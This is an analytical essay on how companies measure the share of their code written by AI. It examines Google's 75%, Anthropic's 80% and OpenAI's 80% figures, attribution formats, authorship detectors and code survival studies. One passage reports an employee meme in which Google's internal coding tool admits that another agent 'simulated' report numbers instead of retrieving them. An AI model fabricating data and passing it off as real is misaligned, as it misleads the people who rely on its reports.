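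Even an accurate co-author line applies to the whole commit, so one accepted completion looks the same as a thousand lines written by an agent. Comments inside the code can be more precise. Mao and colleagues searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each one described. They checked 100 of the functions by hand and found that 87 had been correctly identified. But most programmers presumably don't leave such comments, so code without one could have been written by a person or an AI. For their human comparison group, Mao and colleagues used code from before the earliest sign of AI in each project.

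### A common format for traces

In January 2026, Cursor published a draft of Agent Trace, a format meant to record AI's part in code line by line and to be readable by any tool. For each file, a trace lists ranges of lines, the conversation with the AI that produced them, and whether the contributor was human, AI, mixed or unknown. To find out who wrote a line, a program looks in the project's history for the commit that last touched it, then opens the trace for that commit. As the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) notes, the history alone shows that someone modified a line but not whether that was a human, an AI or both.

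The format depends on the commit history, which programmers often rewrite. Before merging, they may combine several commits into one or move them to a new starting point, and a trace can then refer to a commit that is no longer in the history. Cursor leaves this problem to tool builders.

The "mixed" category also doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. In the example, a tool could record the agent's 300-line draft, including the 60 lines that were replaced, as one mixed range. The AI share is then 75% if mixed lines count as AI and 0% if they don't, although the agent's surviving lines make up 60% of the code.

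### Guessing from style

If nobody kept records, researchers can use a classifier to try to recognise an agent's work by its style. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, after hiding the agents' signatures. Given one agent commit and one human commit, their best detector would rate the agent's as more likely to be agent-written about 86% of the time.

That is much less useful than it sounds, because only 5.9% of the commits in the test carried an agent's signature. With so many human commits, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more errors than hits. At best, a third of the commits that a detector flagged were signed agent commits. (Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, which nobody could check.)

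The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10, so telling the agent to write shorter messages might remove much of the evidence. Detectors also did worse on agents they had not been trained on. One that had not been trained on Claude Code performed barely better than chance on it.

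*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a far higher score of 97.2%, but for an easier task. Every pull request came from one of five agents, and the classifier only had to identify which one.

### Asking programmers

A company without logs can ask its engineers how much of their code AI writes, and surveys collect the same kind of estimate on a larger scale. The answers depend on how each person interprets the question, so the commenter with the "automated keyboard" could truthfully answer either 90% or 10%.

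People may also generalise from their own team. According to the same forum post, an Anthropic employee claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. The post's author, who had talked privately with employees, believed this was true of a minority of teams and that the company average was about 50% of merged lines.

Some programmers also have reasons to overstate or understate their use of AI. Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines to an open-source media player. The project's maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. The commits carried no agent's signature, so no one could settle the dispute.

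### What "approved by engineers" adds

Google's announcement said that engineers had approved the AI-generated code. But Tabachnyk and colleagues include review in their definition of a changelist at Google, so a reviewer would have to approve the 400 lines in the example whether AI had written 240 of them, all of them or none.

Approval shows that a person has taken responsibility for letting the code in, which matters if something breaks, but it doesn't show who wrote the code. "Approval" could also mean either that the engineer directing the agent accepted its work or that a second engineer reviewed the finished change. The second engineer is more likely to notice a mistake that the first overlooked.

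Tran and colleagues provide partial evidence of how much reviewers catch. They found that AI-generated C++ changes attracted 1.92 times as many comment threads that had to be resolved before submission as human-written ones, and took 19% longer to merge. These ratios don't adjust for size, and the median AI change was 89 lines, compared with 33 for human changes. After merging, engineers rolled back AI changes slightly less often than human ones. Reviewers and automatic tests therefore seem to stop most of the serious errors.

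Reviewers were worse at stopping inefficient code. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by humans, and memory use grew about 8% more. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a review and whether inefficient AI code got through. An engineer's approval is therefore decent evidence that code works, weaker evidence that it is good, and no evidence of who wrote it.

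## Which code is included: new code, merged code or the whole codebase

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind the company's June 2026 claim, gives two figures for the share of the company's code written by AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged to production, while Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are also counted. The first figure comes from an attribution system and the second from executives' estimates, so the choice of code may not explain the whole difference. Other choices about which code to count can change the percentage much more.

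### From everything drafted to the whole codebase

A company could count all the code drafted in a period, only the code merged in that period, or the whole codebase. It could also count only the merged code that remains at a later date, such as six months on. Counting everything drafted gives the widest total for a period and includes even scripts that someone ran once and deleted.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put AI's share of the company's merged lines at about 50%, but its share of all code that was at all useful at "probably closer to 90% than 50%". If AI wrote 50 of every 100 merged lines and every useful line that wasn't merged, its share would reach 70%, halfway between the two numbers, with 67 unmerged lines for every 100 merged, and 90% with 400. The estimate therefore requires a lot of useful unmerged code, which is plausible at a company where researchers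 write scripts for single experiments.

AI companies also produce code that hardly belongs in any of these totals. A model in training may answer huge numbers of programming exercises, producing code that nobody intends to use as software. The post leaves out this code and code used as training data. A company that counted such code could probably report a share close to 100%, regardless of how much its engineers used AI.

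The share also depends on what period counts as "new". *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 projects behind widely used software packages for commits with an explicit disclosure of AI involvement. These made up 0.48% of all commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026, but 2.93% over the full year. While the share is rising, a company will report a higher figure if it counts only the last month's code instead of the last twelve months'.

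The share also depends on which projects are counted. For the first half of 2026, the same analysis found a share of 4.13%, whereas the analyst firm RedMonk counted fifteen large projects and found less than 1%. Some of the difference arises because RedMonk searched for two kinds of declaration and the wider analysis searched for four. A company could similarly raise its share by counting only the teams or programming languages where agents are common.

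### What companies leave out

A company's total may include tests, configuration files, documentation, prototypes, research code, automated migrations and files generated by a tool. Companies rarely say which of these they count, and AI's part can vary greatly from one category to another.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the effect of one such filter, which excludes generated files and vendored code (other people's software copied into a project). The researchers collected merged pull requests by agents and by people from 215 public projects. Almost a quarter of the 854,139 added lines were in folders for these kinds of code. The folders held 34.1% of the lines in the human pull requests, 3.8% of those from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 0.3% of those from Devin. These figures imply that excluding the folders raises the agents'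 share of added lines by about nine points, from between 30% and 33% to between 39% and 42%. The shares themselves depend on how the researchers assembled their sample, so they don't measure how common agents are.

Leaving out documentation and configuration had a smaller effect. Rahman and colleagues dropped every pull request that added no source code, which removed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 38% of the human ones, so the agents' share rose from 49% to 52%. The same filter might lower the AI share at a company that relies on Claude Code. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that close to half of Claude Code's pull requests edited files in Markdown, a format used mostly for documentation, while human pull requests did so less often.

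Migrations complicate the percentage because rule-based tools may have done them before AI arrived. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) explains that Google has long had special infrastructure for changes across its whole codebase, and that it turns to language models where rule-based tools would be hard to maintain. Suppose engineers and AI each write 50,000 new lines in a month, and a rule-based tool rewrites another 20,000. The AI share is 50% if the company ignores the tool's lines and 42% if it counts them as non-AI code. If a language model does the migration instead, the share rises to 58%, even though engineers still write the same 50,000 lines.

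Older bots cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) studied 182 public projects over thirteen months. The average project had about 2,274 commits, of which 170 named an AI co-author and 1,861 were human. The other 243 or so presumably came from bots that do chores such as updating dependencies. AI's share of commits is 7.5% if these bot commits are counted and 8.4% if they aren't. Robbes and colleagues exclude them by definition, dividing AI-assisted commits by the sum of human and AI-assisted ones.

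Anthropic says the lines not credited to Claude in its 80% figure include auto-generated code and other items that no human wrote by hand. If such items made up half of the remaining 20%, excluding them would raise Claude's share to 89%. Anthropic's measure is conservative in this respect, and another company with the same working habits could report a higher number by excluding such items from its total.

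### New code and old code

A codebase of 1,000,000 lines gains 100,000 lines in a year, and AI writes 75% of them. If nobody deletes anything and AI wrote none of the old code, AI has written 75,000 of 1,100,000 lines, or 6.8% of the codebase. At that pace, AI's share of the codebase would take twenty years to reach half. At a startup that wrote its first line this year, the same 75% would be AI's share of both the new code and the whole codebase.

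Google's 75% applies to "all new code", as quoted in Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Xia and Miller's introduction cites it alongside a claim that AI produces close to 30% of Microsoft's codebase. Although Google's percentage is higher, a literal 30% of an old codebase would be more startling. For AI's share to reach 30% within a year, the company in the example would have to add about 667,000 lines instead of 100,000. I'd be surprised if Microsoft meant that; "codebase" in such statements probably refers loosely to recent code.

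The AI-written share of the whole codebase is still useful for some purposes, because somebody has to maintain all of it. Xia and Miller measured the share of each project's code that agents had written by the end of each month. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit the next month was a fix were about 8% higher. This is a correlation, but it concerns a project's accumulated code, which a share of new code doesn't measure.

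If the year's new code had replaced 100,000 old lines instead of adding to them, AI's share of the codebase would be 7.5%, so deletions on that scale make little difference. Deletions may also have become rarer. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that changes updating or removing code more than a year old have fallen by 74% since 2023, based on 623 million code changes analysed by GitClear, a company that sells programming statistics. However, if GitClear measures these as a share of all changes, a large enough increase in new code would produce the same drop even if programmers updated and removed old code as often as before.

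### More code or less typing

Suppose a team's engineers write 100 units of code a month. They start using an agent, which adds 300 units, and still write their own 100. The AI share is 75%, but AI has replaced none of the code they wrote themselves. On a second team, engineers cut their own writing from 100 units to 25 and leave the other 75 to an agent. The AI share is again 75%, but total output is unchanged and AI has replaced three quarters of what the engineers used to write.

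To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how much total output has changed. Anthropic publishes this too. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when Claude's share was still tiny. Call the 2024 level one unit. Claude wrote more than 80% of the eight units, or at least 6.4, which leaves at most 1.6 for everything else. Even if engineers had stopped typing altogether, Claude could have replaced only one unit of their earlier work, so at least 5.4 of its units came on top. (The calculation is rough, because the eightfold increase describes a typical engineer and the 80% covers all merged code.)

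The 1.6 is an upper limit on the code people wrote, because it also includes auto-generated code and any of Claude's lines that the attribution system missed. People at Anthropic may therefore be typing more than in 2024 or much less. The numbers do show that most of Claude's code is additional. Anthropic says some of it is work nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up.

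Output has also grown elsewhere. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* gives a total of 986 million commits for that year. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's essay, the site was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Commits vary in size and many may be automatic, so this doesn't mean fourteen times as much code. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, which draws on developers' own estimates at more than 400 companies, also found that the AI share and the size of pull requests had risen together.

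According to the October 2025 post, additional code is likely to be worth less on average, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code". A commenter objected that this could be true of merged code only if quality at Anthropic had fallen a great deal, since developers are responsible for what they submit. Both could be right, because well-written code can still have little value. For example, a web page for viewing one experiment's results can be well written even if no engineer would have spent a day building it.

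### Equal steps in the percentage

If people's output stays fixed, the amount of AI code follows from the share:

AI code = human code × AI share ÷ (1 − AI share)

| AI share | AI code per 100 human lines | Total lines |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 125 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 75% | 300 | 400 |
| 80% | 400 | 500 |
| 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 2,000 |

If the amount of human-written code stays the same, going from 50% to 75% means three times as much AI code, and going from 20% to 80% means sixteen times as much. At high percentages, large changes in the amount of AI code barely move the percentage. AI code more than doubles between 90% and 95%, and an attribution error could easily create or hide that five-point difference.

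AI's output grows less if total output stays fixed and AI replaces human code than if human output stays fixed. With total output fixed, AI writes four times as much at 80% as at 20%, and one and a half times as much at 75% as at 50%. Semafor gives Google's reported shares as 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Those shares are consistent with AI's output tripling each time, if human output stayed fixed, or with it doubling and then growing by half, if total output stayed fixed.

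### How much AI-written code lasts

If AI-written lines were removed or replaced much faster than human-written ones, AI's share of merged code would overstate its share of the code that remains. For a 75% share to fall to 60%, AI code would have to be half as likely to survive as human code. Studies of public projects have not found a gap nearly that large.

Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines, excluding vendored and generated files, from the day they merged until someone changed or deleted them or 2025 ended. Every line had at least five months to change. When each pull request counted equally, 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed by the end. Within the same project, agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate (95% confidence interval: 7% to 25% lower). When each line counted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result, and the difference was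 no longer statistically significant.

In the first two weeks, agent and human code changed at similar rates. People or agents had changed 8.3% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 12.0% of the lines from Devin and 9.6% of the human lines. The labels are imperfect, though. Of the 325 merged agent pull requests that the researchers inspected, agents had made all the substantive changes in 67%, while 22% were mixed and 6% were entirely human work.

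Filtering out generated files also matters here, because rebuilding such a file can change every line at once. Counting each line equally, 30.1% of human lines had changed within months excluding generated files, and 50.3% including them. The figure for agents was nearly the same either way.

Xia and Miller found that 75.8% of lines written by agents and 65.6% of lines written by humans survived to the end of their study. The agents' lines were newer on average, so they had had less time to change. After adjusting for age, project and file type, the researchers estimated that agents' lines changed at an 11% higher rate, with a confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. The difference was clearer for bug fixes, which altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days.

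Popescu and colleagues found a less favourable result for agents. They sampled 1,560 commits by each of five agents and the same number by people, then checked whether every added line was still intact after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits were intact more often at each point, but the differences were small. Longer commits are also more likely to fail this test, because a single changed line is enough. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit would have a 55% chance of staying intact and a 376-line commit only a 2% chance. Those are the median sizes of the human and Claude Code pull requests in the study, counting both additions and deletions. Because the researchers used the agent's initial commit, some changes may have happened during review, before the code was merged.

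*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reran five published designs, including these last two, on one set of data and found that changing a single choice could alter each result. In its own 88 analyses, code from agents that developers direct and supervise to varying degrees, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Of 22 comparisons across projects, 15 showed Devin's code changing faster when the researchers treated every line as independent, but only three did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

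Companies that sell engineering statistics report much larger numbers for churn, which is code changed or removed soon after it is written. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* says heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users. They also produced four to ten times as much durable code, so their churn per durable line was roughly 0.9 to 2.3 times that of non-users. Much of the ninefold difference again comes from the larger volume of code, and GitClear acknowledges that the gap in output is partly due to which developers use AI most.

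Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It reports that churn rose by 861%, while the number of large pieces of work completed per developer rose by 66%. Completed work isn't measured in lines, so the two percentages don't show what fraction of the new code was short-lived.

If a company's merged code was 75% AI-written and survived at the raw rates from Xia and Miller, AI would have written about 78% of the surviving lines. If the two rates were swapped, the share would be 72%. Most of this evidence comes from public projects and 2025 agents, so a company's own rates could differ, but they would have to differ enormously to change the percentage drastically.

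Rewriting can have a larger effect on the count of new code, because every replacement is counted again. Suppose a person writes 100 lines that stay as they are, and an agent writes 100 lines and later replaces all of them twice. The agent has merged 300 of the 400 new lines, or 75%, but wrote only half of the 200 that remain. Agents do revise their own work, and in the projects Xia and Miller studied, agents' commits made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines.

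## What Google's 75% can mean

Google's executives have been quoting a share of AI-generated code since October 2024, most recently 75% in April 2026. None of the statements came with a definition. But Google's researchers have published measurements from some of the same months, and comparing them with the executives' figures rules out some definitions and makes one look likely.

### The statements in order

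The series begins with the October 2024 earnings call, where Pichai (2024) told investors that "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers". On the April 2025 call, he said the figure was well over 30% and described it as checked-in (merged) code that involved people accepting AI's suggestions. Kanchwala later gave the 2025 figure as around 30%, omitting Pichai's "well over".

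The next two figures came from the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, who was answering analysts' questions about costs. In October 2025, an analyst asked where Alphabet, Google's parent company, could still save money while its spending on data centres grew. Ashkenazi offered coding as an example of higher productivity, with "now nearly half of all code generated by AI" (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). In February 2026, when the company was planning to invest $175 to $185 billion that year, another analyst asked what efficiencies would help pay for it. Ashkenazi said, "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents", and added that Google's own engineers then review them (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*). At an investor conference on 3 March, she again mentioned "the percent of code that's generated by AI" but gave no number, and said that engineers "validate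 or test it" (Alphabet, 2026).

Pichai announced the 75% figure on 22 April at Cloud Next, Google's annual conference for business customers. In his blog post, he gave the share as 75% of all new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. In the speech he said "nearly 75%", so the number is rounded. In its recap, Google Cloud (2026) described the question for the audience as how to "move AI into production across your entire enterprise", and Pichai presented Google as already doing so. The figure isn't wrong just because it was announced at a sales event, but the setting helps explain why nobody described the method.

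Google's executives have since talked about coding without updating the share. A week after the announcement, in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi listed "the use of coding internally" among the company's efficiencies. In July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described a team working on the Chrome browser that expected to fit two years of work into three months. As of early December 2026, 75% still appears to be the latest figure.

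### From accepting suggestions to code written by agents

Google's description of AI-written code changed along with the percentage. In October 2024 and April 2025, Pichai described engineers accepting what AI produced, which is how code completion works. By February 2026, Ashkenazi was describing agents writing the code and engineers reviewing it. Taken literally, Ashkenazi's figure of half in October 2025 covered code from every kind of AI, while the same figure in February covered code from agents alone, and completion would have added to AI's total share.

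Ashkenazi more likely repeated the autumn figure in newer terms. In February she introduced it as "coding productivity that Sundar mentioned in the past", and in March she went back to "generated by AI". Pichai's April post also gave 50% as the figure for the previous autumn. If the February number had been new, AI's share would have stayed the same for three months, just when agents were becoming the usual tool at AI companies, and then risen by 25 percentage points in eleven weeks.

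Ashkenazi's October answer also loosely refers to "all code", where Pichai says "all new code". AI can hardly have written half of Google's whole codebase, so Ashkenazi must have meant new code. These were spoken answers from the head of finance to questions about money, so a difference of one word is weak evidence that Google changed what it measures.

Journalists also changed Pichai's term, "AI-generated", to a form of "write". Keegan reported in Sherwood News that AI "is now writing 75% of new code", and The Decoder's headline, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, makes the same change. "AI-generated" covers an accepted suggestion, a function from a chat window and an agent's finished change. Pichai didn't claim that agents wrote three quarters of the code, though a reader could easily conclude this because the post went on to describe "truly agentic workflows" in which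 engineers direct autonomous systems. The 75% claim would still be true if agents wrote 55% and engineers accepted completions amounting to another 20%.

### What the April wording settles

The April wording makes clear that the figure is for new code and covers AI output in general. It also specifies approval by engineers. Keegan took this to apply to all the code, which Google's review process requires anyway.

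However, the AI-written code counted in the 75% probably doesn't include everything AI drafted, because code that an engineer discards or a reviewer rejects hasn't been approved. The count could still include some code that never merged, if "approved" means only that the engineer directing the agent was satisfied with it.

Pichai did not say in April whether "new" meant merged. A year earlier, he had described the figure as checked-in code, which suggests that it did if Google kept the same measure. A company reporting on its engineering would also have good reason to count merged code, since drafts and one-off scripts are harder to track and less relevant to its products.

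The unit could be characters, lines or whole changes. Nor did Pichai explain how Google attributes a draft that an engineer has partly rewritten.

It is just as unclear which files count, and how Google counts migrations could matter a good deal. Pichai's post described a complex migration that agents and engineers completed together six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. If Google counts each altered line as new, a few large migrations could noticeably raise AI's share in the months when they merge.

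A smaller uncertainty is whether the figure counts code written with other companies' tools. The Decoder reports that Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, but also cites a Business Insider report that some employees at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, may use Anthropic's Claude Code. If Google's records cover only its own tools, they would either omit code written by Claude or count it as written by people. These employees are probably too few to change the company-wide figure much.

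The period matters more, because Pichai's "today" could refer to a week, a month or a quarter. AI's share at Google seems to have risen by three or four points a month over the preceding year (see the next comparison). At that pace, the average for a quarter is three or four points lower than the figure for its last month.

### Comparing the public figures with Google's research

Google's researchers have measured AI's share in at least three ways that cover all or much of its engineers' everyday coding. Two use the character formula, one without pasted text and one with it. The third, from Tran and colleagues, measures the bytes in submitted changes. The table compares these measurements with the public statements. Values marked "est." are estimates, explained below.

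| Month | Public figure | Characters, no pastes | Characters, with pastes | Bytes in submitted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | – | 50% | 20% (est.) | – |
| October 2024 | more than 25% | – | 24% (est.) | – |
| March 2025 | – | 70.6% | 28.7% | – |
| April 2025 | well over 30% | – | – | 29% |
| October 2025 | nearly 50% | – | – | 51% (est.) |
| February 2026 | about 50% | – | – | 65% (est.) |
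| March 2026 | – | – | – | 69% |
| April 2026 | 75% | – | – | 73% (est.) |

The formula without pastes does not fit Pichai's figures. It had already reached 50% in June 2024, four months before he spoke of "more than a quarter", which would be an odd way to describe more than half. By March 2025 it was 70.6%, more than double the figure he gave investors a month later. The 75% of April 2026, only slightly higher than that, could come from this formula only if the 50% he gave for the previous autumn came from a different measure. He would then have been comparing two different measures in one sentence.

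The version with pastes fits the public figures much better. Its 28.7% for March 2025 is only slightly below the public figure from that spring. Google's engineers published only the version without pastes for June 2024, but a rough conversion is possible. In March 2025, pastes made up about 59% of characters. If they were equally common in June 2024, accepted and typed text made up the other 41%, and AI's half of that was about 20% of all characters. A straight line from 20% in June to 28.7% the following March gives 24% in October, just short of "more than a quarter". The assumption about pastes could easily be off by enough to close that gap or widen it.

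This version can't explain the later figures, at least in its original form. It covers completion and small edits on request. Even if engineers in March 2025 had accepted AI text in place of everything they typed, AI's share would have reached only 41%, because pastes made up the other 59%. To reach 75% while people typed and pasted as much as before, AI would have had to supply about 214 characters for every 29 it supplied in March 2025, more than seven times as many. Agents can produce that much text, but a tool that suggests a line at a time to a typing engineer can't.

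The byte measure includes agents, and it fits the later figures best. If the share rose steadily between the two months that Tran and colleagues report, it was about 51% in October 2025, when Ashkenazi said "nearly half". Continuing the line for one more month gives 73% in April 2026, when Pichai said "nearly 75%" on stage. Only February is far off, at 65% against "about 50%", and that is the statement that looks like a repeat of the autumn figure. (The literal reading survives here as well. If AI tools together produced 65% of the code in February, agents alone might have produced 50%.)

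The byte measure also matches Pichai's descriptions. It applies to submitted code, as "checked-in" suggests, and counts code from completion, chat and agents together, as "AI-generated" suggests. If Google used this measure, the 75% would mean that AI tools produced about three quarters of the characters in newly submitted code. Anything an engineer rewrote would count as the engineer's.

This is an inference from a few numbers, and Google has not connected its public figure with the system that Tran and colleagues describe. Two measurements and a straight line are also a weak test. Almost any reasonable measure would have risen steeply at a company switching to agents that year, and several might have been near 50% in October and 75% in April. In April 2025, the only month with both a public figure and a byte measurement, the byte measurement was 29%, lower than Google's "well over 30%".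 The difference might arise because Tran and colleagues cover only the company's major languages, or because Google's public figure has a different source.

If the source is the same, the 75% also leaves out bytes without a usable record. If one byte in ten had no record and people had typed all of them, AI's true share would be 67.5%. If agents had written them all through a tool that the system failed to log, it would be 77.5%.

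A count of lines is harder to test because none of these measurements gives AI's share of lines across Google. AI's shares of lines and characters often differ by several points but tend to rise together, so a share of merged lines could fit the public figures about as well as the byte measure does.

Google's figure is less likely to be a share of whole changes. By June 2024 engineers were accepting as many characters from AI as they typed, so a large majority of changes with new code must have contained at least one accepted suggestion, unless a minority of engineers did nearly all the accepting. The share of changes with any AI-written code would then have been far above the quarter Google first reported. The share drafted entirely by agents would have been below a quarter, because agents were barely in use at the time. Google could conceivably be using either count for 2026, but it would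 have had to adopt it after the series began.

### If the method changed

Google may well have changed its method, since its 2024 formula was not designed for agents. The two measures that fit best were nearly equal in spring 2025, at 28.7% for characters including pastes in March and 29% for submitted bytes in April. If Google switched from the first to the second around then, the public series would show no jump, even though it would measure text entering the editor before the switch and text in submitted changes after it.

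A switch at another time, or to another measure, could have produced a large jump. For example, dropping pastes in March 2025 would have added 42 points, more than the rise from 50% to 75%. Readers therefore can't tell from the public figures alone how much of the 25-point rise reflects a change in how people work.

The paper by Tran and colleagues is the best reason to think that most of the rise in Google's figure is real. They used one method throughout, and their figure rose by 40 percentage points in eleven months. So even if Google's public figures weren't all measured the same way, AI's share of the company's new code grew very fast over that period. The exact share in April 2026 is less certain.

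The early figures, "more than a quarter" and "well over 30%", are the weakest in the series. Both are minimums from when code completion was the main tool, so the 75% is not simply three times as much of the same thing.

### Reactions inside Google

A month after the announcement, 404 Media (2026) reported that Google employees were mocking the company's AI tools on Memegen, an internal message board for memes. The reporter saw dozens of these posts. One employee estimated that colleagues had shared between the high hundreds and thousands of them in the past year, with more appearing whenever Google launched a product or its internal coding tool, Jetski, broke down.

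Most of the jokes are about quality. The most popular one that 404 Media describes, with more than 400 upvotes, shows an employee asking Jetski where the numbers in a report came from. The tool replies that another agent had "simulated" them instead of taking them from live systems. Another joke contrasts the AI demonstrated at Google's developer conference, which writes an operating system, with the AI an employee uses at work, which makes up data fields.

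A third meme, which more than 160 people gave a thumbs up, is about the "approved by engineers" part. It shows the author of a change as a dancing Barbie, "vibe coding massive changes" (letting AI write the code with little attention to the details), and the reviewers as a haunted-looking Oppenheimer. Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated changes received more review comments, which gives the joke some support. If reviewers are struggling with the volume, they may read changes less carefully before approving them than they did when a colleague had typed every line, although the rollback figures in the same paper show no sign of that.

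None of this contradicts the 75%. A tool can write most of a company's code and still annoy the people who have to correct its output, and a few hundred votes are a small sample of a very large workforce. One employee's account is what one would expect if AI wrote most of the code. The employee told 404 Media that AI had "relieved the pressure and bottleneck of code generation", but that testing, build times and human review had become the bottlenecks instead.

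In a more serious complaint in the same article, an employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", such as by claiming that a project would have taken much longer without AI. Estimates of time saved depend on a guess about work that never happened. A share of code comes from records, so it is harder to inflate in the same way. But the employee added that AI could easily generate 100 separate tasks, while finishing the job still required human intervention and took as long as ever. If Google counted generated code before it merged, this activity would raise the percentage. If it counts only merged code, unfinished work would not raise it, though engineers under pressure to use AI could still do so by having an agent make edits that they could have typed in seconds.

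404 Media quoted a Google spokesperson, who said the company encourages its engineers "to vigorously test and critique our internal tools" and uses their feedback to improve them. The spokesperson said it was critical to "maintain humans in the loop", but did not explain how Google calculates the 75%.

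## What OpenAI's 80% can mean

Google's 75% is the company's statement about its own code, but OpenAI's 80% began as advice to startup founders, in a sentence that doesn't mention OpenAI's code.

### What Brockman said

Alfred Lin, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, interviewed Brockman on stage on 20 April 2026 before an audience of mostly founders. The video came out ten days later. Lin asked whether startups would have to rebuild their products whenever a better model appeared, and how Brockman would advise "a set of startup founders" to build. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, he told them to "lean in". He said agentic coding tools went from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" over the course of December, and immediately explained that this meant going "from being kind of a sideshow to being the main thing" that a programmer does. He then predicted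 the same shift for all computer work in 2026 and turned to a new product feature.

English speakers often say "you" about an experience they share, so "your code" may include the code of OpenAI's programmers. Brockman also began with "we went from". But he hedged with "I think" and "like", and he didn't mention a measurement or the company's codebase. Lin then asked how OpenAI uses Codex, its coding agent, differently from everybody else, which suggests Lin took the previous answer to be about programmers in general.

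### From "your code" to the company's code

The Next Web, citing Business Insider, reported that Brockman had said AI was writing roughly 80% of OpenAI's code. It dated the remark to Thursday, the day the video came out, although the talk took place on a Monday. The article doesn't quote his 80% remark, but it does quote another, "it's hard to know what percent is not", and links it to a podcast from late April.

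Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the 80% figure in an answer about "your code". When he discussed OpenAI's code on the podcast, he gave no number. Readers could easily conclude that he had given a figure for the company and then commented on it, but the evidence is weaker than that.

The article is more careful than its headline and offers two interpretations: AI writes 80% of the lines committed to OpenAI's codebase, or AI plays some part in 80% of the coding work, even if only through autocompletion. It favors the second because of the podcast remark. It doesn't address the possibility that the 80% was never a statistic.

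### The same numbers on a podcast

Brockman had used the same pair of numbers in early April. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked him what had happened in December 2025 to make people trust an AI to write code for hours without interruption. Brockman answered that new models went from "being able to do like 20% of your tasks to like 80%", so people needed to reorganise their work around AI.

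This sentence closely resembles the one he used at Sequoia, but it measures something different. A programmer's tasks include planning, reading and debugging as well as writing code, and programmers don't necessarily give an AI every task it can do. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks in a week and an agent could do eight of them. The programmer gives it four, and those four produce 300 of the week's 1,000 merged lines. The agent could do 80% of the tasks, but it did 40% of them and wrote 30% of the code.

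Brockman's example was also about ability, and it doesn't show how much of anyone's working code came from AI. For years he had tested models by asking them to build a website that had taken him months when he was learning to program. During 2025 the task took about four hours and several prompts, and in December a single prompt was enough.

Brockman also uses 80% rather loosely. Less than three minutes before the remark about code, he told the Sequoia audience that AI was "about 80% of the way" to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). In the interview with Kantrowitz, he had put it at 70 to 80% and called the question more a matter of "vibe" than of science. Nobody can measure progress towards AGI to the nearest ten points, so when he says 80% he may mean "most of it".

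The podcast remark in The Next Web's article is the one that is clearly about OpenAI. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the episode page for the Knowledge Project podcast, gives "it's hard to know what percent is not" as his answer to how much of the company's own code AI writes. If Brockman had a measured OpenAI figure of 80% in mind, he would have known that the remaining share was 20%. He may have meant that AI writes almost all of the code, which would be more than 80%, that human and AI work are too mixed to separate, or that nobody has counted. None of these fits a measured 80%. A casual comment can't show that OpenAI keeps no records of AI's share, but it suggests that Brockman wasn't quoting from them.

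### Code written by "Codex users"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a stronger-sounding claim in October 2025, that "Codex users" were writing almost all new code at the company. That describes the share of code written by people who use Codex, though a listener might take it to mean that AI wrote close to 100%. An engineer who asks Codex one question and types everything else is still a Codex user, and all of that engineer's code counts.

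Suppose ten engineers merge 10,000 lines in a month. Two have Codex write all their code and merge 3,000 lines each. Seven use it occasionally and merge 500 lines each, of which Codex wrote 100. The last engineer doesn't use it and merges 500 lines typed by hand.

| What the team measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who use Codex | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| Code merged by Codex users | 9,500 ÷ 10,000 lines | 95% |
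| Code written by Codex | 6,700 ÷ 10,000 lines | 67% |
| Codex's share for the average engineer | (2 × 100% + 7 × 20% + 0%) ÷ 10 | 34% |

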